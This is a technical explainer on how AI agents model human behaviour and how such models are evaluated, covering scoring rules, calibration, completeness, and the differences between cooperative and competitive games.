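# Evaluating models of human behaviour for AI agents that interact with people

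## What is a model of human behaviour, and what do agents use it for?

A human model is a program that gives the probability of each thing a person might do next in a given situation. AI agents that work with people or play against them often rely on one, because the outcome of an agent's action depends on what the person does at the same time or just after. A self-driving car, for example, must predict where the vehicle ahead will go. Developers of chat assistants also use human models to simulate customers, so they can test a new version without recruiting hundreds of people.

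*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to illustrate how coordination fails when an agent has a wrong expectation about its partner. A person and an AI agent earn points by putting three onions in a pot, letting the soup cook and serving it on a plate. One soup is ready, and a second pot still needs an onion. The layout makes it easier for the person to fill pots and for the agent to serve, so the team would do best if the person added the onion while the agent fetched a plate. But the person seems to be heading for a plate. An agent that assumes its partner is optimal will expect the person to add the onion, so it will go for a plate as well, and nobody will fill the pot.

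### Policies and best responses

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every available action in each situation, with the probabilities in any one situation adding up to 1. The probability of action $a$ in situation $s$ is usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$. A human model is a policy that describes a person, written $\pi_H(a \mid s)$. The kitchen game has six actions (four directions, standing still, and "interact", which picks up or puts down an object), so a human model for it returns six probabilities at every step.

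Models differ in what counts as the situation. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that helps people build houses in the game Minecraft. Their human model also takes in the person's goal, because the next block someone places depends on the house they have in mind. It predicted better when it had the history of play as well as the current state. In game theory, *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (2018) gives a more general definition of a behavioural model, as a function that returns a probability distribution over a player's actions for every possible game.

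The agent has a policy too, $\pi_R$. A best response is the policy that earns most if the other party behaves exactly as assumed:

$$BR(\pi_H) = \arg\max_{\pi_R} J(\pi_H, \pi_R)$$

Here $J$ is the agent's expected total reward when the two policies interact. In a cooperative task, the person receives the same reward.

An example with invented numbers shows how the human model affects the agent's choice. Suppose that when the agent fetches a plate, the team earns 10 points if the person adds the onion and 2 if the person also fetches a plate. When the agent adds the onion, the team earns 6 points if the person fetches a plate and 4 if the person also reaches for an onion. If the person fetches a plate with probability $q$, the agent's expected score is $10 - 8q$ for fetching a plate and $4 + 2q$ for adding the onion. The agent should therefore fetch a plate if $q$ is below 0.6 and add the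 onion if it is above 0.6. If the true value of $q$ is 0.65, a model that predicts 0.95 still leads to the right action, while a model that predicts 0.55 leads to the wrong one, even though its prediction is more accurate.

### How researchers build human models

The easiest approach is to assume that the person acts optimally, which requires no data on people. Developers often make this assumption without stating it. An agent trained by self-play practises with copies of itself, so it ends up suited to a partner who plays as it does. Carroll and colleagues saw such agents settle on one direction around a simulated ring-shaped kitchen and keep colliding with human partners until the humans gave way.

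A milder assumption is noisy optimality: people usually choose well, and they make costly errors less often than cheap ones. Its standard form is the Boltzmann model, which *Human irrationality* (2021) states for single actions. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$\pi_H(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{b} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,b))}$$

The value $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward that the person can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and the sum in the denominator runs over all available actions $b$. The number $\beta$ sets how rational the person is. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is uniformly random, and as $\beta$ grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best action. If the person's only options are adding the onion ($Q = 2$) and fetching a plate ($Q = 1$), the probability of adding the onion is 50% at $\beta = 0$, 73%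 at $\beta = 1$ and 95% at $\beta = 3$.

However, no value of $\beta$ from zero upwards gives the plate more than 50%, because the Boltzmann model never makes a worse action more likely than a better one. With the invented scores above, an agent that relied on this model would go for a plate every time, even beside a person who always does the same. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, illustrate the same weakness with a person who walks to work by route A four days running, although route B is the shortest. If the model takes the person's reward as known, it still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each departure from the best choice as an independent accident. They instead apply the exponential rule to whole policies rather than single journeys, so that the model can detect a habit and use it in later predictions. On recorded play from three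 Overcooked kitchens, the Boltzmann model predicted people no better than random guessing, whereas the version with habits came close to a model trained on much more human data. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects more broadly that random noise cannot account for all the ways in which people fall short of optimal choice.

Behaviour cloning trains a human model by supervised learning to copy recorded human actions, without assumptions about what people want. For each recorded situation, training adjusts the model to give more probability to what the person did. Carroll and colleagues had between 12 and 17 usable recordings of pairs of people for each kitchen, which they split to train two separate clones. Because they had so little data, they described each situation by 64 hand-picked features, such as the relative position of the nearest onion. The clones still sometimes got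 stuck repeating an action that had no effect, so the researchers made them move at random after three steps in the same place. Behaviour cloning captures habits and slips that a theory of rational choice would miss, but it needs recordings from the task in question, and a clone from one environment may not transfer to another. Some of the human models in the Minecraft work started with a clone and added a search for actions that bring the house closer to completion.

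Cognitive models from psychology try to represent the process behind a choice. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) consider someone who looks for a misplaced phone in several odd places. The search looks irrational to an observer who knows where the phone is, but it may be sensible for someone whose memory has faded. Their model first corrupts the record of what the person has seen, then computes what the person would believe from that record, and finally applies the Boltzmann formula to those beliefs. Running the model backwards gives an estimate of how forgetful someone is from their actions. Fewer than 100 steps were enough in simulation, but the paper does not test the method with real people. Behavioural game theory instead models how people reason about other players. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016) describes a model in which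 the simplest players choose at random, players at higher levels respond noisily to those below them, and the prediction is a weighted average over the levels.

Language models are the most recent addition. A developer can prompt a general-purpose model to play a person with a certain goal, or fine-tune one on messages that real users wrote. The "action" is then usually a whole message, and the policy is a probability distribution over messages. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompted models convey what the user is supposed to want but write in an unusually polished and exhaustive way. The best of them passed a test of naturalness in only 10.2% of conversations. Fine-tuned models sound more like users but tend to stray from the task, for instance by ending the conversation before they have stated all the requirements.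 Some recent designs borrow from psychology. *HumanLM* (2026) generates a description of the user's beliefs and emotions along with the reply, and *COGENT* (2026) gives a simulated computer user separate, editable components for perception, memory and choosing actions.

### Three uses

An agent that learns by trial and error needs far more practice than people can provide, so developers have it practise with a model of human behaviour instead. Carroll and colleagues placed a clone inside the game and treated its moves as part of the environment. The trained agent approximates a best response to the clone, so it also adapts to the clone's faults. The model therefore has to cover the range of things people do and react plausibly in situations that arise only once the agent starts to change its play.

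In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained the same initial chat assistant several times, changing only the simulated user it practised with. In a study with 283 participants, the assistant that had practised with a prompted model won 51% of comparisons with the untrained version, which is not statistically different from chance. The assistant that had practised with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58%. Their explanation is that prompted models are too predictable, whereas people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. That seems plausible, but the win rates alone do not establish it.

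A planner, a program that compares possible courses of action before choosing one, can also use a human model to predict what a person will do. At each step, the Minecraft assistant searches through sequences of its own actions and estimates what each would lead to, using a neural network's predictions of the person's likely next action and the likely shape of the house. *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports an early experiment with 65 people in which a robot that passed utensils planned with predictions from a prompted language model. It showed preliminary gains over a planner that considered only the immediate step.

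A forecaster has to predict quickly and accurately what the person will do in the current situation, including what they would do after actions that the agent is only considering. Making predictions fast enough can mean leaving out detail. Carroll and colleagues kept the computation manageable in their planning experiments by making the clones deterministic, so the planner received a single predicted action instead of a set of probabilities. The planner did well when it had the exact model of its partner, but it got stuck in loops when it planned with one clone and played with another made from different recordings of the same kitchen.

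In the remaining use, the model stands in for people when developers test an agent. Such a stand-in is a human proxy, and a proxy that plays the customer or user of an AI assistant is a user simulator. The important thing here is that the agent gets the score it would have got with real people. Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, write this as a condition on measured performance:

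$$|M(CA, U) - M(CA, U^*)| \le \varepsilon$$

$M$ is the performance of a conversational agent $CA$, $U$ stands for the real users, $U^*$ for the simulated ones, and $\varepsilon$ for the error the tester will accept. Suppose two agents succeed with real users 10% and 20% of the time. A simulator that gives 5% and 80% ranks the agents correctly but makes a modest improvement look very large. A simulator that gives 15% and 25% is much more useful.

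For training, by contrast, Bernard and Balog want a simulator whose behaviour resembles that of real users as closely as possible. In their experiment, closer resemblance often didn't come with a more accurate estimate of the agent's success rate. In one case, the simulator that resembled the reference users more closely on both measures of similarity gave an estimate that was off by 80 percentage points, while a less similar one was off by 20. The correlation between the rankings by resemblance and by accuracy was negative in 60% of comparisons. The study is small, with only four simulators in each ranking, and a formula with hand-set weights determined which conversations were labelled successful. The results show that a simulator can do better on one goal and worse on the other, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice.

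### Recorded-data tests and interactive tests

A recorded-data test compares a model's predictions with behaviour that was recorded beforehand, so the agent cannot influence it. Laidlaw and Dragan, for example, took games between two people and had each model predict a player's next action from the play up to that point. In an interactive test, the agent acts on the model's predictions and the other party responds. Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people online, paired each with one of three agents, and counted the points each pair earned. The other party can also be a human proxy, a program that stands in for a person. This makes the test cheaper, but the proxy may not behave as a person would.

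Recorded-data tests are quick, and anyone with the recordings can repeat them. But they cover only the situations that arose in the recordings, and an agent that acts on a model's predictions may steer the person into different ones. People also adjust to their partner. Some of the 60 participants learned to keep out of the way of a stubborn agent, which a clone with fixed behaviour cannot do. Interactive tests capture these effects, but their results are harder to explain, because when a pair earns few points, the fault may lie in the human model, the planner or the training. Researchers can also use recordings of the games from an interactive test to check predictions afterwards.

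### Rare model errors and human mistakes

A "rare error" can be the model's or the person's, and which one is meant affects what a test should measure. A rare model error is an infrequent but large misprediction by the human model. The driverless-car company Waymo (2024) described one such case, in which two of its cars hit the same towed pickup truck a few minutes apart. The pickup sat at a persistent angle to the tow truck, and the software mispredicted where it would go. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, a filing with the US road-safety regulator, the fault arose only in the rare case of a vehicle towed this way. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo began updating its fleet's software on 20 December 2023. The second collision shows that an error that is rare across all driving can still recur as soon as the same situation does.

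A human mistake is an action that is poor by the person's own aims, whether or not the model predicted it. The cook who wants a high score but goes for a plate when the pot needs an onion makes a human mistake. If the human model had given the plate a 90% probability, there would be no model error, and the agent could add the onion itself. If the model had given the plate 1%, the action would be both a human mistake and a large misprediction. Human mistakes can also be frequent. Someone who wants a short walk to work may still take the longer route every morning, and a model that allows for habits can predict this.

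## How should the match between predicted and actual choices be scored?

A human model gives probabilities, but a recording only contains what someone did. If the model gave 70% to fetching a plate and the person picked up an onion, the model may have been wrong, or the person may have done the less likely thing. One action isn't enough to tell which, so researchers combine many predictions and actions into a score. *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models* (d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues, 2023) lists seven scores that are common in research on how people play games, and which model comes out best can depend on the score used.

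Whichever score researchers choose, they should compute it on data that they did not use to fit the model. Otherwise, a very flexible model can score best just because it has fitted the noise in one sample. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) compared models on ten sets of experimental data using cross-validation, which means fitting each model to one part of the data, scoring it on the rest, and repeating this with different splits.

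### Six scores

Suppose $n$ people have faced the same situation. Let $\bar p_a$ be the share of them who chose action $a$, and $f_a$ the model's predicted probability of $a$. When there are several situations, researchers usually score each one and average the scores.

Top-choice accuracy is the share of people who took the action that the model thinks most likely:

$$\text{accuracy} = \bar p_{a^*}, \qquad a^* = \arg\max_a f_a$$

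Chess researchers call this move-matching accuracy. It is easy to understand, but it depends only on which action the model rates most likely. With two possible actions, a model that gives one of them a probability of 51% gets the same accuracy as a model that gives that action 99%.

The error rate, as d'Eon and colleagues define it, uses the probabilities themselves:

$$\text{error rate} = \sum_a \bar p_a (1 - f_a)$$

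The error rate is how often you would be wrong if you guessed each person's action by drawing at random from the model's probabilities. If the model puts all its probability on one action, the error rate is 1 minus the top-choice accuracy.

Log loss, also called cross-entropy, is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what each person did:

$$\text{log loss} = -\sum_a \bar p_a \log f_a$$

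With natural logarithms, an action adds 0.11 to the total if the model gave it a probability of 90%, 0.69 if the model gave it 50%, and 4.61 if the model gave it 1%. Some papers report this total, called the negative log-likelihood, instead of the average. The total doubles if twice as many people choose in the same proportions, so it is hard to compare between experiments of different sizes.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the log loss minus the lowest log loss that any prediction could have had on the same data:

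$$\text{KL} = \sum_a \bar p_a \log \frac{\bar p_a}{f_a}$$

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, uses squared differences. For each person $i$, the action they took counts as 1 and every other action as 0:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \left(f_a - \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]\right)^2$$

Squared L2 error compares the prediction with the observed shares instead of with each person's action:

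$$\text{squared L2} = \sum_a (f_a - \bar p_a)^2$$

d'Eon and colleagues illustrate the differences with a game in which a player can either "defect" or "cooperate". In an experiment with 10 people, 6 defect. One model predicts 60% defection and another predicts that everyone defects. The table extends their example to all six scores. The last column shows what happens to the 60% model with a different group, in which 9 of 10 people defect.

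| Score | Model says 60%; 6 of 10 defect | Model says 100%; 6 of 10 defect | Model says 60%; 9 of 10 defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-choice accuracy (higher is better) | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Error rate | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Log loss | 0.67 | infinite | 0.55 |
| KL divergence | 0 | infinite | 0.23 |
| Brier score | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Squared L2 error | 0 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

### Proper scores

The 60% model matches the first group exactly, but its error rate is 0.48, higher than the 0.40 for the model that predicts everyone defects. If the model gives defection a probability of $f$, the error rate on these ten people is $0.6 - 0.2f$, which falls until $f$ reaches 1. On any data, the error rate is lowest for a model that puts all its probability on the most common action. Top-choice accuracy gives the two models the same score.

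A score is proper if a model gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. (The definition here is the strict one, under which any other prediction does worse.) To check log loss, suppose people really defect with probability $p$. The expected loss is $-p \log f - (1-p)\log(1-f)$, and its slope with respect to $f$ is

$$-\frac{p}{f} + \frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

The slope is zero only at $f = p$, where the loss is lowest. The Brier score's slope is $4(f-p)$, so its minimum is also at $f = p$. KL divergence and squared L2 error are also proper, because they differ from log loss and the Brier score, respectively, by an amount that depends only on the data.

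Mean absolute error fails this test, even though it is zero when the predicted and observed shares match. It adds up the absolute differences between the two. Suppose that two thirds of all people defect and a model is scored on ten participants. d'Eon and colleagues calculate that a model that predicts the true two thirds has an expected error of 0.243, while one that predicts 70% has a lower expected error of 0.235. This happens because the expected error is lowest at the median of the possible results, which is seven defectors out of ten.

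Wright and Leyton-Brown conclude that models that give probabilities must be scored by the probability they assign to what people did, not by accuracy. This makes sense for an agent that weighs several possible human actions. Top-choice accuracy is easier to defend when the agent uses only the model's most likely action, as the planner in the Overcooked study did.

The choice of score also changes how models rank on real data. d'Eon and colleagues compared three models on the traveller's dilemma, a game in which two players each claim a sum of money. Both receive the lower of the two claims, but the player who claimed more pays a penalty to the other. In a version with a high penalty, 76% of participants made the lowest possible claim. The Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is a best response to the other's, predicts that everyone will do so. This prediction had a lower error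 rate than the two behavioural models, which spread their probabilities over more claims, but it ranked second by squared L2 error and last by log loss.

A proper score measures the quality of a model's probabilities, but a model with a better score can be less useful to an agent. In the invented kitchen example, where the true probability of fetching a plate was 65%, the agent earned half a point more on average with the model that said 95% than with the one that said 55%. Yet the 55% model has the better (lower) expected log loss, 0.67 against 1.08, and the better expected Brier score, 0.475 against 0.635.

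### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with how often things happen. Suppose that on 200 occasions a model gave a 20% probability that a person would fetch a plate. If the person fetched one on about 40 of them, the model is calibrated at that level. If the person fetched one on 90 of them, the probability should have been 45%. Exact probabilities seldom repeat, so researchers group them into ranges, such as 15% to 25%. They can do this even if no situation occurs twice, because they group predictions by probability and not by situation.

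Good calibration is not enough to make a model useful. Suppose someone fetches a plate on half of all occasions, mostly when a soup is ready. A model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated. A model that predicts 90% when a soup is ready and 10% when it isn't is also perfectly calibrated if the person behaves that way, but it is far more informative. Its Brier score is 0.18, compared with 0.50 for the first model. Errors can also cancel out within a group. A model that always predicts 20% looks calibrated if the true probability is 5% in half the situations and 35% in the other half.

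Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, gives a real example of poor calibration, with people as the forecasters. In one of the data sets, 76 psychology professors and graduate students estimated the chance that each of 44 published studies would replicate. Their average estimate was 54%, but only about 32% replicated. Their Brier score was 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. (Bowen counts only one of the two outcomes, so these values are half of what the formula above gives.)

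Giving every study a 32% chance would have scored about 0.22, although nobody knew beforehand that 32% was the figure to use. Bowen puts the best achievable score at 0.16, and getting there from 0.22 would require telling strong studies from weak ones. A rule that assumed all the published findings were false, and so gave each study a 2.5% chance, scored 0.31, the same as the psychologists, even though it was too pessimistic and they were too optimistic. Calibration is therefore worth looking at separately from the overall score.

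### Comparing scores between groups of people

In the last column of the table, the 60% model is scored on a group in which 9 of 10 people defect. It fits this group worse than the first, but its log loss falls from 0.67 to 0.55 and its Brier score from 0.48 to 0.36. (d'Eon and colleagues give the log losses as 0.29 and 0.24 because they use base-10 logarithms.) The scores improve because the second group is easier to predict: a perfect prediction would have a Brier score of 0.48 on the first group and 0.18 on the second. A developer who saw only the model's scores could conclude that it had become more accurate.

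KL divergence and squared L2 error avoid this problem, since both are zero for a perfect match and rise when the model is applied to the second group. However, KL divergence is infinite if even one person chooses an action to which the model gave zero probability. Suppose that, of 100 people, 1 chooses the first of three actions, 19 choose the second and 80 choose the third. One model predicts 0%, 20% and 80%, which is nearly right. Another predicts 0%, 100% and 0%. Both have an infinite KL divergence because one person chose the first action, but their squared L2 errors are 0.0002 and about 1.3.

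d'Eon and colleagues propose five axioms that a score should satisfy. Two of them are about comparing predictions. If one prediction is at least as close as another to the observed share of every action, and closer for some action, it must get a better score. The same must hold for expected scores on new data, with the true probabilities in place of the observed shares. These requirements are stronger than propriety, because a proper score only has to put the perfect prediction first, and it may rank two imperfect ones in the wrong order.

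The other three axioms are meant to make the score itself meaningful. The score should depend only on the shares of people who chose each action, not on how many people took part or in what order. If the prediction stays the same and the data move closer to it, the score should improve. A perfect match should score zero, though the paper calls this its most subjective axiom and accepts that another reference point might suit some problems better.

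Of the seven scores that they examine, only squared L2 error satisfies all five. It belongs to a larger family that also does, in which each score has the form

$$L(f, \bar p) = \sum_a \left[\, b(\bar p_a) - b(f_a) - b'(f_a)(\bar p_a - f_a) \right]$$

Here $b$ is a convex function (its graph curves upwards) whose slope $b'$ must be finite everywhere from 0 to 1. With $b(x) = x^2$, the formula gives squared L2 error. With $b(x) = x \log x$, it gives KL divergence, but the slope of that function is infinite at zero, so KL divergence fails when a model gives a zero probability. Otherwise, KL divergence also ranks predictions as the first axiom requires.

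The practical case for squared L2 error over the Brier score is narrower than the axioms may suggest. On any one data set, the Brier score exceeds squared L2 error by the same amount for every model (0.48 for the first group in the defection example), so the two scores always agree on which model is better and by how much. Squared L2 error is preferable for measuring how close a model is to a perfect match, or for comparing its performance on different groups. d'Eon and colleagues do not object to training models with the Brier score, which is easier to compute on large data sets.

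### When situations seldom repeat

To compute an observed share, researchers need several people who faced the same situation. This is easy in a laboratory game, where hundreds of participants can see the same table of payoffs, but much harder in a long interaction. A round of the Overcooked game in the study by Carroll and colleagues lasts 400 steps. The situation at each step includes where both cooks stand, which way they face, what they hold and what is in every pot, and few of these combinations will come up twice.

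If only one person has been in a situation, the observed share is 1 for the action they took and 0 for the rest. Squared L2 error is then the same as the Brier score, and KL divergence equals log loss. The advantage of a zero for perfect predictions also disappears, because a model can only get zero by being certain of each action in advance. d'Eon and colleagues acknowledge that their axioms about the meaning of the score are not very compelling in such cases. Researchers could pool similar situations, but d'Eon and colleagues leave the question of which ones are similar enough to future work.

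The paper's axioms on comparing predictions are designed for models with a few parameters that a researcher can inspect. Such models can rarely reproduce the true probabilities, so researchers nearly always have to choose between imperfect predictions. For high-capacity models such as deep neural networks, the paper says that propriety is sufficient.

This seems right if there is enough data to bring a network close to the truth. But the clones in the Overcooked study were neural networks trained on very few recordings, and there is no reason to think they came close. When neither model is close to the truth, propriety does not guarantee that the better one gets the better score. The Brier score satisfies both axioms on comparing predictions and doesn't need repeated situations, so it would be a sensible addition to log loss here.

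### Confident errors and the probability floor

Log loss has no upper limit. If the person took an action that the model gave a probability of one in a thousand, that prediction adds 6.9 to the total, and a probability of one in a million adds 13.8. The Brier score for a single prediction can't exceed 2. A few confident errors can therefore determine which model scores better on log loss while making little difference to the Brier score.

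Carroll and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested how well different models predicted the people in their study. Besides the clones, they used self-play agents and agents trained with a small population of others as models of people. These agents were often almost certain of an action that the person did not take. To avoid numerical overflow, the researchers counted any probability below 0.001 for the action a person took as 0.001, which was about a tenth of the lowest probability that the human models had given to any action people took.

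The floor limits the loss from any single step to 6.9. It reduced every model's loss, but reduced it most for the agents trained without human data, because they were most often confidently wrong. The floor therefore narrowed the reported gap between those agents and the clones.

A floor on predicted probabilities can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model gives 75% to the action taken on each of 100 steps. Its log loss is 0.29. A second model gives the action taken 90% on 99 steps but only one in ten billion on the remaining step. Its log loss is 0.33 without a floor and 0.17 with a floor of 0.001. Lower is better, so the second model ranks first only with the floor. If there are only two possible actions, the Brier score also favours the second model, by 0.04 to 0.125. Which ranking is more useful depends on how much damage that one error could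 do when an agent acts on the prediction.

A floor also means the score is no longer strictly proper, because a model can be scored as if its probabilities added up to more than 1. With a floor of 0.001, the total is 1.005 for a model that gives 100% to one of the six kitchen actions and nothing to the other five. The effect is tiny at that level but grows with the floor. d'Eon and colleagues object to the related practice of adjusting a model's predictions to remove the zeros. They argue that this adds an important new parameter and no longer tests the original model. Anyone who reports a log loss with a floor should at least say what the floor was, and it would help to give results for more than one value.

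### How well could any model do?

People in the same situation do different things, and the same person may act differently on another day. If 65% of people in a certain situation fetch a plate and the rest add an onion, the best a model that sees only that situation can achieve on average is a top-choice accuracy of 65%, a log loss of 0.65 and a Brier score of 0.455. The error that even the best such model would make is called irreducible error. It makes raw scores hard to interpret, because 60% accuracy may be close to the limit in one task and poor in another.

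Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, propose a measure that takes this limit into account. Completeness is the share of the predictable variation in the data that a model captures:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{baseline}} - E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{baseline}} - E_{\text{best}}}$$

$E$ is the expected error under the researcher's chosen score. The baseline is a naive rule, such as guessing at random, and "best" is the lowest error any model could achieve with the same information. A model gets 0% if it does no better than the baseline and 100% if it does as well as possible. Since the formula uses only differences between errors on the same data, it gives the same result for the Brier score as for squared L2 error.

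The 2019 working paper, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, works through an example with 8,906 answers from 179 students. Each student looked at 50 lotteries with two possible outcomes and stated the lowest certain payment they would prefer to each one. The baseline predicted the average payout of the lottery and had a mean squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, in which people weigh gains and losses separately and distort probabilities, had an error of 67.38. That looks poor next to zero. To estimate the best achievable error, the researchers used a lookup table that predicted the average answer to each lottery in the training data, and its error was 65.58. The completeness of prospect theory is therefore

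$$\frac{103.81 - 67.38}{103.81 - 65.58} = \frac{36.43}{38.23} \approx 95\%$$

Expected utility theory, which has no distortion of probabilities, reached only 11%.

Completeness can also correct a misleading comparison of error rates. Fudenberg and colleagues tested a model of how people choose among three actions in a game they have not played before. The model's top choice was wrong 49% of the time on one set of games and 44% on another, but its completeness was almost the same (68% and 67%) because the lowest achievable error also differed (41% and 34%). On games in which one action had a much higher payoff than the others against a random opponent, the model was wrong 28% of the time and its completeness was 97%.

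In a third task, people typed strings of eight coin flips that were supposed to look random, and models had to predict the last flip from the first seven. Always saying 50% gives an error of 0.25. The best theory had an error of 0.2492, a tiny improvement, but even the lookup table only reached 0.2441. The theory was 14% complete, so it missed a good deal of the structure in people's choices.

Like squared L2 error, the lookup table needs many observations of each situation. There were about 178 answers for each lottery and 164 strings for each sequence of seven flips. Most moments in a kitchen game or a conversation can't be observed that many times. A developer could replace the table with the most accurate model available, but that model may not reach the lowest achievable error, which would make completeness look higher than it is.

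The limit also depends on what the model knows about each person. Fudenberg and colleagues sorted students into three groups by their answers to five of the lotteries and made separate predictions for each group. In a test on part of the same data, this reduced the lookup table's error from 65.58 to 55.45. A model can therefore be nearly complete for people in general and still miss a lot that is predictable about an individual. For an agent that spends hours with one person, the limit that takes into account what is known about that person is more relevant.

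A model may also have high completeness because it is flexible. With enough adjustable parameters, it can fit many patterns of behaviour, including ones that people never show. Researchers therefore pair completeness with a measure called restrictiveness. *Theory as data compression* (2026) explains that restrictiveness is tested by checking how well a model can approximate artificial data sets. A restrictive model fits most of them badly, so a good fit to real behaviour is stronger evidence in its favour.

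Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, instead measures how well a theory predicts before it is fitted to the data. She drew parameter values from a distribution based on earlier studies and applied them to the lotteries over gains from the same experiment. Expected utility theory kept 85% of the completeness it had when fitted to the data, prospect theory kept 66% of its own, and a theory based on aversion to disappointment kept only 3%. This test is closer to the situation of an agent that meets new people and has to rely on what its developers learned from others.

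Both analyses of the lotteries need only one predicted number per lottery, which does not show how much people differ. A model could get the average answer right and still be useless to an agent that needs to know how likely an unusual answer is. Einsiedler therefore also treats each theory as a prediction about a whole population and uses a proper score to compare the predicted spread of answers with the observed one. On this test, neither expected utility theory nor disappointment aversion could produce as much variation as the participants showed.

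## Do cooperative and competitive agents need different kinds of accuracy?

A person's unexpected mistake can help an agent in a competitive game and hurt it in a cooperative one. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games in which the agent chooses left or right, and then the person chooses left or right. In the competitive game, the person loses whatever the agent wins. The agent expects the person to choose well, so it goes right, where it should earn 3. The person makes a mistake, and the agent earns 7 instead. In the cooperative game, both get the same reward. The agent goes left because it expects the person to pick the option that gives them both 8. The person makes a mistake, and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

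The agent wrongly expected good play both times. That expectation is cautious against an opponent, whose best move is the worst one for the agent, but optimistic with a partner, whose best move is also the best one for the agent.

### The minimax guarantee

A game is zero-sum if one side's gain always equals the other's loss. For two-player zero-sum games, the mathematician John von Neumann proved that

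$$\max_{\pi_R}\min_{\pi_O} J(\pi_O,\pi_R) \;=\; \min_{\pi_O}\max_{\pi_R} J(\pi_O,\pi_R) \;=\; v$$

Here $\pi_O$ is the opponent's policy, and $J$ is again the agent's expected reward. The left expression is the most the agent can secure if the opponent responds to its policy as harmfully as possible. The middle expression is the least the opponent can hold the agent to if the agent responds as well as possible. Both equal $v$, the value of the game, which is zero when the two sides start on equal terms. A policy that reaches the maximum on the left earns at least $v$ on average against any opponent, which is called the minimax guarantee. In these games, such a policy is also the agent's half of a Nash equilibrium.

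The agent doesn't need a human model to get this guarantee. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes the success of self-play in chess, Go and poker, even without human data, to the guarantee. In such games, an accurate human model only helps the agent win by more.

In a cooperative game, an equilibrium policy offers no such protection. In the kitchen example, which uses invented scores, the team earns 10 points if the agent fetches a plate and the person adds the onion. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither could do better by changing their action alone. But fetching a plate guarantees only 2 points, because the person may fetch one too. If the agent instead fetches a plate 20% of the time and adds the onion otherwise, the team averages 5.2 points whatever the person does. That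 is the best possible protection against a partner who wants the team to score badly, but with an ordinary partner who would have added the onion, the team loses almost half of the 10 points it could have earned.

The kitchen has another equilibrium, in which the agent adds the onion and the person fetches the plate for 6 points. To choose between the two, the agent needs to know what the person is likely to do. Bakhtin and colleagues make the same point about conventions in general, with language as their clearest example. An agent that learned to communicate by playing with copies of itself would almost certainly not speak English, however much computing power it had.

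The number of players also matters. In a three-player zero-sum game, two players can gain by working together against the third, so the third can play its equilibrium strategy and still get less than its equilibrium payoff.

### Betting on a human model

Even in a two-player zero-sum game, an agent loses the equilibrium policy's guarantee once it relies on a human model to win more. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy plays each move a third of the time. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, it averages zero against anyone, including people who are easy to predict. MIT Technology Review's *How to Win at Rock-Paper-Scissors* (2014) reports that the first large-scale measurements of human play revealed a pattern that opponents can exploit.

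Suppose a model predicts that the opponent will play rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. The best response is to always play paper, which beats rock and loses to scissors. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the agent gains an average of $0.4 - 0.3 = 0.1$ a round when the model is right. If the opponent really plays rock 30% of the time and scissors 40%, the agent loses an average of 0.1 a round. The prediction error is small, since the model's log loss is 1.12, compared with 1.10 for predicting one third for each move, but it turns the expected gain into an equal loss. If the opponent notices that the agent always plays paper and switches to always playing scissors, the agent loses 1 every round.

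The agent can reduce the risk by using the best response only some of the time and the equilibrium policy otherwise.

| Share of rounds with the best response | Gain if the model is right | Loss if rock and scissors are swapped | Loss to constant scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

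With a simple mixture, the gain and the worst loss shrink in proportion, so the worst loss is always ten times the gain. The agent can improve this ratio by choosing its departures from equilibrium more carefully. If it plays rock a third of the time, paper two thirds and never scissors, it earns 0.067 a round when the model is right and loses at most 0.33. A simple mixture with the same worst loss earns only 0.033. Dropping scissors helps because scissors loses to the rock that the model predicts, and the agent still plays enough rock to limit its losses if the opponent switches to scissors.

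The worst loss in these examples is the policy's exploitability, which is how far its reward can fall below the value of the game against the opponent best suited to beat it:

$$\text{ex}(\pi_R) = v - \min_{\pi_O} J(\pi_O, \pi_R)$$

Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, the policy without scissors has 0.33, and the equilibrium policy has zero.

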